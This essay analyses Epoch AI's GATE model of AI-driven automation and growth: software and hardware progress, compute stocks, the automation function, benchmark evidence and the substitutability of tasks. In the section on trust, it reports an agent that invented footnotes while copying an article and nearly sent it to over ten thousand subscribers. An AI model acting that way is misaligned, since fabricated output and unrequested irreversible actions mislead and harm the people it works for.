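Kaplan's disclosure probably raises the estimate of algorithmic progress. If recent models used less compute than outsiders assumed, better software must explain more of their ability. This holds only if the overestimates have grown over time, since a constant error would cancel out of a growth rate. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, whereas the benchmark study attributes just over half of that growth to it. Sixfold annual progress would also help explain how fairly small training runs could advance the frontier. At that rate, 10^26 operations at the end of 2026 would achieve as much as 3.6 × 10^27 did with the software of January 2025.

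AI companies could provide a measurement that needs no benchmarks. Kaplan's article includes a chart of the loss of Anthropic's models over time, published in reply to a similar chart from OpenAI. Anyone who also knew a company's scaling curve could convert each fall in loss into growth of effective compute. But the charts cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, when models learn to predict text. They miss the gains from reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, and these gains include some of the progress that matters most for automating work.

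The growth rate may also have changed recently. In the benchmark data, frontier progress speeds up from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year in April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models. This is weak evidence, because the same procedure detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none.

### When software would reach its ceiling

If software efficiency kept growing sixfold a year, it would reach GATE's ceiling of 10,000 times the starting level in 5.1 years, early in 2030. At GATE's own starting rate, this would take more than 17 years. Both figures assume constant growth, but the simulated path is more gradual because the model slows progress as software nears the ceiling. Under the paper's continuous-time equation, if growth started at sixfold a year and nothing else slowed it, software would be about 300 times as efficient after five years and would approach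 the ceiling slowly after that.

A faster measured rate also weakens the argument for the ceiling, which is based on the assumption that software can repeat its gains since 2014, which came at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Sixfold annual progress is 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, and another decade of it would bring nearly eight orders of magnitude, the top of the range that GATE allows. If a user raises the growth rate without changing the ceiling, the simulation would show software progress running out around 2030, mainly because the ceiling was derived from the older, slower rate.

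### Chip prices and chip sales

The hardware figures are better measured. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, while the cost of the hardware doubled every year. Each dollar therefore bought about 26 percent more computing than the year before, close to GATE's 27.5 percent. The match is partly luck, because the figure is sensitive to the doubling time. If performance had doubled every eight months, the gain would be 41 percent a year, and at ten months it would be 15 percent.

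At GATE's rate, hardware would take 47 years to improve by the five orders of magnitude that the model allows. This ceiling may be one order of magnitude too high, because Epoch AI derived it from 4-bit arithmetic, while the H100's 10^15 operations per second are 16-bit. With the paper's estimate for 16-bit chips, hardware would still take almost 40 years to reach the ceiling, so any error hardly matters for the next two decades.

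Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips using companies' financial reports and analysts' estimates, because exact sales figures are often secret. It converts the different chip types into H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives that total for January 2026, and 15 million H100s running at full speed would perform about 4.7 × 10^29 FLOP a year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

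Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

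Assuming growth of 3.3-fold a year, the January 2026 total implies a stock of about 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP a year at the start of 2025, fourteen times GATE's default. When Epoch AI calibrated the model, it had two estimates of similar size, 10^29 and 3 × 10^29, but divided by ten because the world was unlikely to devote all of that computing to AI. The newer counts include only AI chips, so dividing by ten now looks excessive, though some reduction is still warranted because no chip runs at full speed all year.

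The same counts give a rough figure for spending. If the stock grows 2.6-fold during 2026, the world adds about 24 million H100 equivalents. GATE's starting price is a little over $30,000 per H100 equivalent, which falls to about $22,000 by mid-2026 at the model's rate of improvement. At that price, the added computing costs slightly more than $500 billion, two and a half times the default.

Operations per dollar may no longer be the best measure of what a chip can do. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Li, estimates how much work the world's chips could do if they ran AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. That capacity rose 4.6-fold while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, so each operation supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. GATE cannot represent this gain well. Its hardware efficiency applies equally to training and inference, and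 its software efficiency improves old chips as much as new ones, but this gain was in inference and came largely with newer chips.

### Testing the adjustment-cost formula

These data also make it possible to test the formula that GATE uses for the cost of building quickly. For the stock to grow 2.6-fold in a year, the world must add 160 percent of the existing stock, plus 30 percent to replace what wears out under GATE's assumption. With x = 1.9 and the default settings, the average price is

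(4.8^4 − 1) / (4 × 2 × 1.9) ≈ 35

times the price without frictions. For growth of 3.3-fold, the multiple is 71. These figures treat each year as one step, as GATE's solver does. If x is instead a continuous growth rate, the multiples are about 15 and 21.

Buyers did not pay anything like that. In March 2025, the leading AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and a hardware cost of $7 billion, according to Pilz and colleagues. That is $35,000 a chip during the boom, compared with the $30,000 that GATE assumes for an H100.

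Even if market prices already include a premium for scarcity, so that the true frictionless price is below $30,000, an H100 would have to cost about $1,000 in a calm market for the formula's multiple of 35 to be right. Better chips are a more promising explanation, since the formula adds cost for their extra performance too. But the multiple is still 35 after removing a 27.5 percent yearly improvement from the 3.3-fold growth, which leaves 2.6-fold growth.

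Supply has sometimes grown very fast. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the computing power it shipped doubled because the mix included more powerful chips. Broadcom is only one supplier and may have taken factory capacity from others. Total AI chip production may also have grown by displacing other products, which would get harder as AI chips' share of factory output rises. The formula could therefore describe the 2030s better than 2025.

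GATE's friction settings are too severe for the first years of a simulation. With its starting stock and price, $200 billion buys 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP a year of new computing. Without frictions, the same money would buy 2 × 10^29. If a user corrects the starting stock to 1.4 × 10^29 and changes nothing else, $200 billion increases the stock by 44 percent, or 14 percent after depreciation, whereas the real stock roughly tripled in 2025. The mildest settings that GATE allows, an exponent of 3 and a timescale of one year, reduce the multiple for 2.6-fold growth to about 4. Its settings for ordinary capital would reduce it to about 2.

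### Returns to research and the chess program Stockfish

Spending and chip counts are at least visible in company accounts. Returns to research are much harder to observe. The usual estimate is a ratio:

returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

Both growth rates are uncertain, because efficiency has to be estimated with the kind of regression described above and nobody keeps a full count of research effort.

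Epoch AI took its figure for the effect of added human research effort, 0.4, from a study of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, because Stockfish had by far the best data. Chess programs are convenient to study because developers can test a new version by having it play the old one. It's less clear that the result carries over to language models, where a single experiment can take thousands of chips. The overall figure of 1.25 draws on several fields, including computer vision. To convert effort into money, Epoch AI multiplied 0.4 by 0.35, its estimate of how much the research workforce grows when spending does, which gives the model's exponent of 0.14. It considers values from 0.0625 to 1.

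Any error in measured software progress directly affects the estimated returns to research. For a given growth in research input, the benchmark study's range of 1-fold to 50-fold software progress corresponds to returns between zero and about 2.2 times the central value.

The estimates may also be biased upward. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the gain from better algorithms appears to be about 3.3-fold. But some new algorithms work better at larger scale, and the company had also tripled its compute. If it used the new algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP, matching that model with the old algorithms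 would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain.

The second method is the right one for asking whether software could keep improving with a fixed stock of chips. In many models, that depends on whether returns exceed one. In this example, the bias inflates the growth rate by 31 percent, and a correction of that size would lower GATE's 1.25 to 0.95. Davidson expects the real bias to be small because AI companies probably compare algorithms every few months, and compute grows little in that time. Public estimates often compare models several years apart, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them.

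Other economic models provide only a limited check on these numbers because they draw on the same few studies. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues take their software figure from a 2024 study of language models that the *GATE* paper also uses. They find, as GATE assumes, that returns to research diminish much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere.

### Conflicting defaults in the GATE paper

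The *GATE* paper gives some of its software settings twice, in a table and in the explanation that follows, and the two versions differ for three of them.

| Setting | Value in the table | Value in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Software ceiling | 10^4 | 10^5 |
| Software research spending | $5 billion a year | $10 billion a year |
| Exponent on software research spending | 0.0625 | 0.14 |

The paper's calculations suggest which values are right. Its argument for the ceiling gives four orders of magnitude, and 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each cost $5 billion. The exponent of 0.0625 is outside the 0.14 to 1 range printed beside it, so someone seems to have swapped the default and the lower limit. The software equation's constant, θ_S, is 0.0307 in both places, and the paper calculates it from $5 billion and 0.14. The appendix still contains two bracketed drafting notes, so the conflicts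 look like leftovers from editing. Epoch AI's documentation refers readers to the paper for the reasoning behind each value.

The choice of exponent changes the effect of research spending more than the choice of ceiling does. With an exponent of 0.0625, doubling the software research budget would speed up progress by 4 percent instead of 10. The higher ceiling would matter less at the pace measured in 2025, because sixfold progress a year covers the extra order of magnitude in 15 months.

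## The automation function: how much work a given amount of compute can do

In GATE, effective compute is valuable only when AI uses it to do work. The automation function gives the share of all work tasks that AI can do at a given level of capability. Capability is the size of the largest training run multiplied by a bonus for extra inference.

Epoch AI pictures the economy's work as a long row of tasks, ordered by how much training compute an AI system needs before it can do them. AI can do a small share of the row at the start. Once capability passes a threshold, each tenfold increase adds the same number of tasks, until AI can do all of them at the training requirement T:

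share = f₀, below the threshold

share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(capability / threshold) / log(T / threshold), between the threshold and T

share = 1, above T

The starting share f₀ is 10 percent by default. The FLOP gap, a concept from Davidson's takeoff model, is the distance from the threshold to T in orders of magnitude. When the gap is narrow, automation spreads quickly once it begins.

Users of GATE set the gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start and T. The starting run is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 10^25.7, and T is 10^36.5, so the distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude. The default fraction of 0.55 makes the gap 5.9 orders of magnitude and puts the threshold near 10^30.6. A system with a capability of 10^33.5 is about halfway across the gap and can do 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.495, or about 55 percent, of all tasks. Each tenfold increase in capability within the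 gap adds about 15 percentage points.

This calculation measures the gap from the threshold, as the equation in *GATE* does. A formula in the paper's appendix measures it instead from the point where AI can do 20 percent of tasks. Under that definition the rise begins earlier, at about 10^29.8, and a capability of 10^33.5 is enough for 60 percent. (The appendix also gives two defaults for the fraction, 0.55 in a table and 0.52 in the explanation.)

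The evidence for these settings is thin. Epoch AI chose 10 percent as the starting share partly because the model then roughly reproduces world spending on computing in the 2000s, and partly because an earlier study found that automation had changed about 10 percent of the task content of production between 1987 and 2017. It set the gap at five orders of magnitude, which it assumed to be a decade of progress, because some predictions put substantial automation within a decade. It chose the straight line on a logarithmic scale because it is easy to work with, and says the model could use any other curve.

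### Digital workers and what they cost to run

The automation function covers only which tasks AI can do. To get the number of digital workers on a task, GATE divides the inference compute assigned to it by the compute needed to match one person for a year:

runtime per worker = 10^(15 + 9i) × max(1, C_i / C_T)^2

Here i is the task's position on a scale from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. C_i is the training compute at which AI can do the task with the least inference compute, and C_T is the training compute of the largest training run. The exponent of 2 is the slope of the trade-off between training and inference compute.

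| Task's place in the row | Training compute for minimum running cost | Minimum runtime per worker, FLOP a year | People whose work one H100 could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | Already within reach | 10^15 | 30 million |
| 25 percent | 10^31.5 | 10^17.3 | 170,000 |
| 50 percent | 10^33.2 | 10^19.5 | 950 |
| 75 percent | 10^34.8 | 10^21.8 | 5 |
| Hardest | 10^36.5 | 10^24 | 0.03 |

The lower end comes from software that reads printed characters, one of the first jobs computers took over. At a million operations per character and 20 characters a second, this software uses about 6 × 10^14 FLOP a year, which Epoch AI rounded up. The upper end comes from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. Epoch AI raised this to 10^24 because brains are very efficient. It considers both ends uncertain by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

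A shortage of compute to run models can hold back automation long after a model is good enough to do the work. GATE's starting stock of 10^28 FLOP a year could run only 10,000 digital workers on the hardest kind of task, even if someone had already trained the model for it. Matching the world's 3.6 billion workers would take 3.6 × 10^33 FLOP a year.

Running AI takes even more compute when inference has to make up for a small training run. Suppose the capability of 10^33.5 in the earlier example comes from a training run of 10^31 and the largest inference bonus GATE allows, a factor of 10^2.5. AI can then do only the easiest 17 percent of tasks with the minimum runtime compute. At the 55 percent mark, the training run is too small by a factor of 10^2.5, so the task takes 100,000 times the minimum runtime compute. One digital worker then needs about 270 H100s, which cost $8 million at GATE's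 starting price. After a training run of 10^33.5, a single H100 could do the work of 370 people on the same task. The planner would leave such a task to humans until the cost came down, so the share of tasks AI can do may be far above the share worth giving to it.

### Where the training requirement comes from

T is the most important number in the function because the threshold depends on it. Epoch AI took T's default value and range from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report. Nobody knew how to calculate it, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, called "biological anchors". One anchor was an estimate of all the computation that animal brains had done over evolutionary history. For others, Cotra started from the human brain and estimated how much training a system would need to handle tasks lasting from seconds to years.

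Cotra then estimated how fast effective compute would grow, and forecast human-level AI in the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that Cotra was right that AI would improve mainly through more compute, but that the forecast was about twenty years too late. The main error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30 percent a year but which was about 200 percent a year according to later data. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson had expected. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the forecast for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

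The known error is therefore in how fast the world approaches T, which leaves T itself untested. Alexander thinks the anchors match AI's apparent progress well, but says this may be luck. Using only the anchor for a human brain with tasks of hours to days would barely change the average.

Several early critics had doubted the whole method. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, but none had done so when Alexander wrote. The blogger Nostalgebraist warned that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses, and the estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be one. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that fixed values for the main inputs made the forecast overconfident. GATE's users can vary T, but each run still uses a single value.

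GATE may also have taken Cotra's estimate without converting its units. Cotra estimated the compute required with 2020 software, whereas GATE counts effective FLOP relative to 2025 software. The paper's explanation of T makes no adjustment for the five years between them. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in the figures Astral Codex Ten cites, the same system would need about 240 times less compute by 2025, and T would be close to 10^34.

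The faster growth rate also undermines the derivation of the FLOP gap. Epoch AI converted a decade into five orders of magnitude, but growth of 10.7-fold a year adds more than ten in the same period. Applying the same reasoning to the faster rate would put the threshold at about 10^36 and nearly all automation within half an order of magnitude. It makes more sense to conclude that predictions about dates are a poor guide to compute thresholds.

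Cotra has revised the forecast repeatedly, first in 2022, to 2040. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of that year, and thought this was much more likely within three to five years.

Some forecasters no longer estimate compute requirements by comparison with the brain. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original AI Futures Model set the compute needed for an "automated coder" by extrapolating the length of software tasks that AI can complete. An automated coder is a system that a leading AI company would give up its human software engineers to keep, if the alternative were to stop using AI for coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Extrapolating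 from task length uses data about actual AI systems, but it covers only one occupation, while T covers all of them.

### Whether some work stays out of reach

GATE assumes that AI will eventually be able to do everything. In an optional setting, the planner considers paths on which automation stops early, but the true path still ends at 100 percent. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, leave open whether AI will reach full automation. They break work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the compute a machine needs to perform each task. The automation frontier moves up this ranking at a constant percentage rate, regardless of what happens in the economy.

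If complexity has an upper limit, the frontier reaches it and full automation arrives on a definite date. In their version of this case, the automated share is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which is GATE's function without the flat stretch at the start. If complexity has no limit, they use

share = 1 − (compute)^(−λ)

Each tenfold increase in compute then automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks. If the human share of tasks falls by 1 percent a year, it halves in about 70 years and never reaches zero. The two curves look similar while AI does only a small share of tasks, so early data can't show which one is correct.

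The argument for a limit on the complexity of tasks people do is that human brains have finite computing capacity. The distribution of task complexity could still have a long tail in practice if society refuses to automate some work, such as that of priests, judges or lawmakers, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs". *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) names this distribution as the key difference between their scenarios.

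The distribution also determines what happens to wages, which GATE does not calculate. At first automation raises wages, because machines make the economy more productive while labour remains scarce. But displaced workers crowd into fewer tasks, which eventually pushes wages down. In one example, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour and the tasks are strong complements. Wages rise until machines do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent. Once machines do about 91 percent of tasks, workers are no longer scarce, and an extra worker earns only as much as an extra unit of capital.

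Investment can postpone this, because more capital makes the remaining human work more valuable. With the savings behaviour and other settings of their simulations, and an unlimited range of complexity, their formulas give these results:

- If the human share of tasks shrinks by 1 percent a year, wages grow by 2 percent a year.
- At 9 percent a year, wages grow fastest, by 18 percent.
- Above 18 percent a year, capital can't keep up and wages collapse, although some human tasks always remain.

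If task complexity has a limit, wages collapse no matter how much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after 20 years and after 5. In the 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly before they collapse, and output then grows by 18 percent a year. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation followed by a long tail of harder tasks. In that scenario, wages collapse but recover once enough capital has accumulated.

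They start with 61 percent of tasks automated, compared with 10 percent in GATE. They chose that figure so that labour initially earns 66 percent of income, while Epoch AI chose GATE's figure to match computing's share of output. Neither number comes from counting tasks, so "55 percent automated" in one model isn't comparable with the same figure in the other.

### Robots, trust and new jobs

The automation function describes physical work poorly. Korinek and Suh argue that computation limits physical tasks too, since walking over uneven ground, for example, takes a lot of it. But a digital worker in GATE consists only of compute, whereas a robotic bricklayer also needs a body, and a new one must be built for each worker replaced. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving vehicles as the main exception. *GATE*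 acknowledges the problem and says that there are no good measurements of the value of physical tasks or the economics of robotics. If 30 percent of tasks needed robots that nobody could yet build, the function ought to level off at 70 percent until those robots existed, however much compute went into training.

Firms may also keep people on tasks that AI can do. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher asked an agent to copy a finished article into a newsletter system. It copied the main text but made up the footnotes, and its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. An employer who has to watch every step saves little labour. Regulation, which GATE leaves out, can also keep people on tasks that AI can do. The Anthropic Institute's 2026 scenario model avoids part of this problem by starting from how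 people already use AI.

Another objection is that GATE's set of tasks is fixed, whereas past automation created new kinds of work. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine old elementary tasks. For instance, writing instructions for AI systems involves defining a goal, drafting a text, reading the output and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did before. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, fits this description in one respect, since it finds that clients are combining tasks in new ways. It also finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Korinek and Suh's reply is a good one about what AI will be able to do, but it is weaker on how much human work remains in the meantime, because a new combination of tasks can increase demand for the steps that AI does badly.

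### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best-known measure of AI's practical ability is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an AI system completes about half the time. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 tasks longer than 8 hours and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

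Cotra suspects that the measure will lose its meaning for longer tasks. A month-long project usually splits into shorter pieces that several agents can do in parallel, so a system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size.

Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. Epoch AI reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter when AI operates a computer through its screen, though they grow at about the same rate. At the other extreme, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AI can often complete very large software engineering jobs when the results are easy to check.

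OpenAI's GDPval covers more occupations, using realistic tasks from many US jobs that hundreds of experts helped construct. GPT-5.2 matched industry professionals on these tasks, yet in February 2026 Epoch AI found that the economic effects were still muted. One reason is that benchmarks need clean, self-contained tasks, and much real work isn't like that. Another is that when AI takes over part of a job, the difficulty shifts to the rest of it. If AI writes better interview questions for a podcast, the host still has to ask good follow-up questions during the recording.

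The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's result as at least as good as the professional's. When the benchmark was released, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent.

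More training compute explains only part of that rise. The testers also gave the newer models better tools and added a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. They say this improved results and let extra spending produce better work. GATE's inference bonus represents this kind of trade between spending and quality.

On these projects, success did not fall as human working time rose. Models failed at transcribing music and playtesting a game, both of which a skilled person does quickly, but took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. These results are consistent with GATE, which orders tasks by the compute AI needs and not by human effort, but nobody can infer that order from a list of occupations or working times.

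The order in which tasks are automated may not be fixed, because AI companies choose what to train for. Epoch AI expects them to favour coding over writing, because the US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000 and only about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly half that pay. Two systems with equal effective compute could therefore be good at different work. In GATE, economic incentives can change when tasks are automated but not their order.

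These results allow a rough test of a prediction implied by GATE's defaults. With sixfold software progress a year, a training run of 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 gives a capability of about 10^30.1 after the full inference bonus. This is below the threshold of 10^30.6, so AI should still be able to do only the 10 percent of tasks it started with. The figure would be 13 percent under the appendix's definition of the gap, and 21 percent with T lowered to 10^34.1 to correct for software progress since 2020.

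The sixfold rise on freelance projects is evidence for the versions in which automation has already begun to spread. It isn't enough to determine the slope, because remote freelance projects are a small and unusual part of the economy's work, and the training compute of most AI models is secret.

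## Bottlenecks: how partial automation raises output

How much AI raises output depends on both the share of tasks it can do and how easily those tasks can substitute for the rest. If AI takes over 30 percent of the economy's tasks and does a thousand times as much of each, people still do the other 70 percent at the old pace, and most products need some of both. GATE's macroeconomic module calculates the gain using the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Much of the dispute between economists who expect modest growth from AI and researchers who expect explosive growth is about this elasticity and how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks.

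### The production function

With its default settings, GATE calculates world output Y as

Y = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

K is capital, A is general productivity and W is a composite of all the tasks that make up labour. The composite treats every task as equally important:

W = (average of w^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here w is the labour that goes into a task. On tasks that AI can do, w is the number of people plus the number of digital workers, and on all others it is the number of people. The substitution parameter ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. *GATE* sets ρ to −0.65, so σ is about 0.61.

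Because ρ is negative, the tasks with the least labour add the most to the average, and a higher average means a lower W. A task with a tenth of the usual labour adds 4.5 times as much as an ordinary task. A task with unlimited labour adds nothing, so it no longer lowers W, but it can't make up for a shortage of labour in the others.

In GATE, bottlenecks arise only between labour tasks. Capital and the composite of those tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution of one, so extra capital can always compensate for scarce labour, though with diminishing returns.

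### The gain when automated tasks become unlimited

Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a share f of tasks. These drop out of the average. If the displaced workers stay idle, every other task keeps its old workforce and W is multiplied by

(1 − f)^(1/ρ)

If the displaced workers instead spread evenly over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as many people. W rises by that factor too, so it is multiplied by

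(1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

When AI takes over 30 percent of tasks, W rises 1.7-fold if displaced workers stay idle and 2.5-fold if they move to other tasks. Output scales with W to the power of 0.65, so if capital stays the same, output rises 1.4-fold in the first case and 1.8-fold in the second.

The result depends only modestly on assuming unlimited labour. If AI did ten times as much of each automated task as people had done, output would reach 1.6 times its old level with mobile workers, and at a hundred times it would reach 1.75. More importantly, GATE starts with 10 percent of tasks automated and enough computing to make those tasks abundant from the first year. Going from 10 to 30 percent therefore multiplies output by about 1.5 rather than 1.8.

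The table repeats the calculation for lower elasticities. The lowest, 0.17, corresponds to the strongest bottleneck that GATE allows, with ρ at −5.

| Elasticity between tasks | Displaced workers | Output multiple, 30% automated | 50% automated | 90% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (GATE's default) | Move to other tasks | 1.8 | 3.1 | 45 |
| 0.61 | Stay idle | 1.4 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | Move to other tasks | 1.4 | 1.9 | 8.5 |
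| 0.3 | Stay idle | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.17 | Move to other tasks | 1.3 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.17 | Stay idle | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.35 |

Whether displaced workers find other work can matter as much as the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Even if tasks could not replace each other at all, moving everyone into the 10 percent of tasks not yet automated would put ten times as many people on each and multiply output by 4.5.

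By default, GATE assumes that workers move freely between tasks, which the paper calls relatively aggressive. Its only alternative assumption is that workers are "born" with the skill for a single task and leave the labour force when AI takes it over, which the paper calls extremely conservative. The real economy is somewhere in between, because changing jobs can involve retraining, searching for work and moving house. If half of the displaced workers found work on the remaining tasks and did it as well as those already there, automating 30 percent of tasks would multiply output by 1.6.

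### From a higher level to a growth rate

A 1.8-fold rise in output is a change in level, so the growth rate depends on how long the rise takes. Over five years it comes to about 12 percent a year, since 1.8^(1/5) is 1.12. Over ten years it is 6 percent a year, and over twenty years 3 percent.

For a steady process there is a simpler rule. If AI takes over x percent of the remaining human tasks each year, displaced workers move freely and capital stays fixed, then

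growth of output ≈ 0.65 × x / (1 − σ)

The formula gives growth of about 1.65 times x at GATE's elasticity and 0.93 times x at an elasticity of 0.3, where x is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks. Growth therefore depends on how fast that share shrinks, not on how much AI can already do. Potlogea and Ho report that growth in GATE's default simulation can exceed 20 percent a year by the time AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Starting from 10 percent automation, the formula can produce that growth only if AI reaches 30 percent within little more than two years, or if capital also grows quickly.

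If automation stalls, x falls to zero and growth fades. Better AI no longer raises output, because the automated tasks are already abundant. Output still grows for a while as capital catches up. If society saves a constant share of its income, capital eventually rises in proportion to output, and the gain from automating 30 percent of tasks increases from 1.8-fold to the full 2.5-fold. After that, output grows only as fast as the population, which grows 0.25 percent a year by default.

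Full automation removes the limit because no task then depends on the number of people, and the economy can buy all the labour it needs. Trammell and Korinek, in their review of growth models with AI, describe this as capital that can "self-replicate". Suppose, for illustration, that each dollar's worth of computers and machines yields 40 cents of output a year, that society reinvests half of this, and that 10 percent of the equipment wears out annually. The capital stock and output then both grow by 10 percent a year, as long as nothing else becomes scarce. Economists call this an AK model because output equals a constant (A) times capital (K).

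*GATE* notes that models of this type usually predict that growth levels off after full automation. If land or natural resources matter for output, growth declines instead. GATE gives these resources no weight by default, but users can set their exponent as high as 0.3.

### Estimates of the elasticity

GATE's value comes from a 2019 review of economy-wide estimates, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. These estimates concern how easily capital replaces labour, and nobody has measured how easily one task replaces another across the economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that the elasticity between capital and labour is an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms can buy more equipment for tasks that machines already do, but they can also automate more tasks. Estimates for capital and labour include both responses, so they overstate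 how well tasks substitute for each other. If this is right, GATE's default is closer to an upper bound than to a central estimate.

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. They cite a 2022 review that finds 0.3 for capital and labour, and two other recent studies that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. If these estimates are upper bounds, the elasticity between tasks could be lower than 0.3.

Computers also provide good evidence that the elasticity of substitution is below one. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as a chip of the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. An elasticity below one predicts such a fall, because the price of a good then falls proportionally more than its quantity rises. But with an elasticity of 0.3 and a fixed set of uses for computers,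 a tenfold rise in computing relative to output would have cut the share more than 200-fold. Evidently, new uses offset most of the decline, so the fall hardly helps in choosing between elasticities of 0.3 and 0.6.

Their historical data allow a sharper test. They estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks in US business each year since 1950. Dividing that rate by 1 − σ gives automation's effect on labour-augmenting productivity, which is output per unit of labour adjusted for labour's share of income. This productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year. With an elasticity of 0.3, automation alone would have raised it by 2.4 percent a year, so people must have stayed about as good at the tasks they kept, which is plausible. With GATE's elasticity, automation would have raised it by 4.3 percent a year, so people would have had to become at least 2 percent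 worse at their remaining tasks every year, unless something else held productivity back.

This would count strongly against GATE's default if the automation rate were reliable. Jones and Tonetti obtained it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines had taken over. They call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it. If the true rate is half as high, GATE's elasticity fits the history well, and the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve each year falls from at least 3.6 percentage points to at least 0.1. Better records of past automation would therefore do a lot to settle the argument about bottlenecks.

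### The case for weak links

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines can do any given task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The two cost the same when a firm switches to machines, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later because machines keep improving at the task, while people would have improved little. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, the US would have lost at least 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity.

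Each task is a weak link because a shortage of any one limits total output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting matrices, a standard calculation in science. Computers do it almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. In Jones's view, growth accelerates only after the vast majority of these weak links have been automated.

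To show how little partial automation may bring, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if a group of tasks that accounts for a share s of GDP became infinitely productive:

output multiple = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

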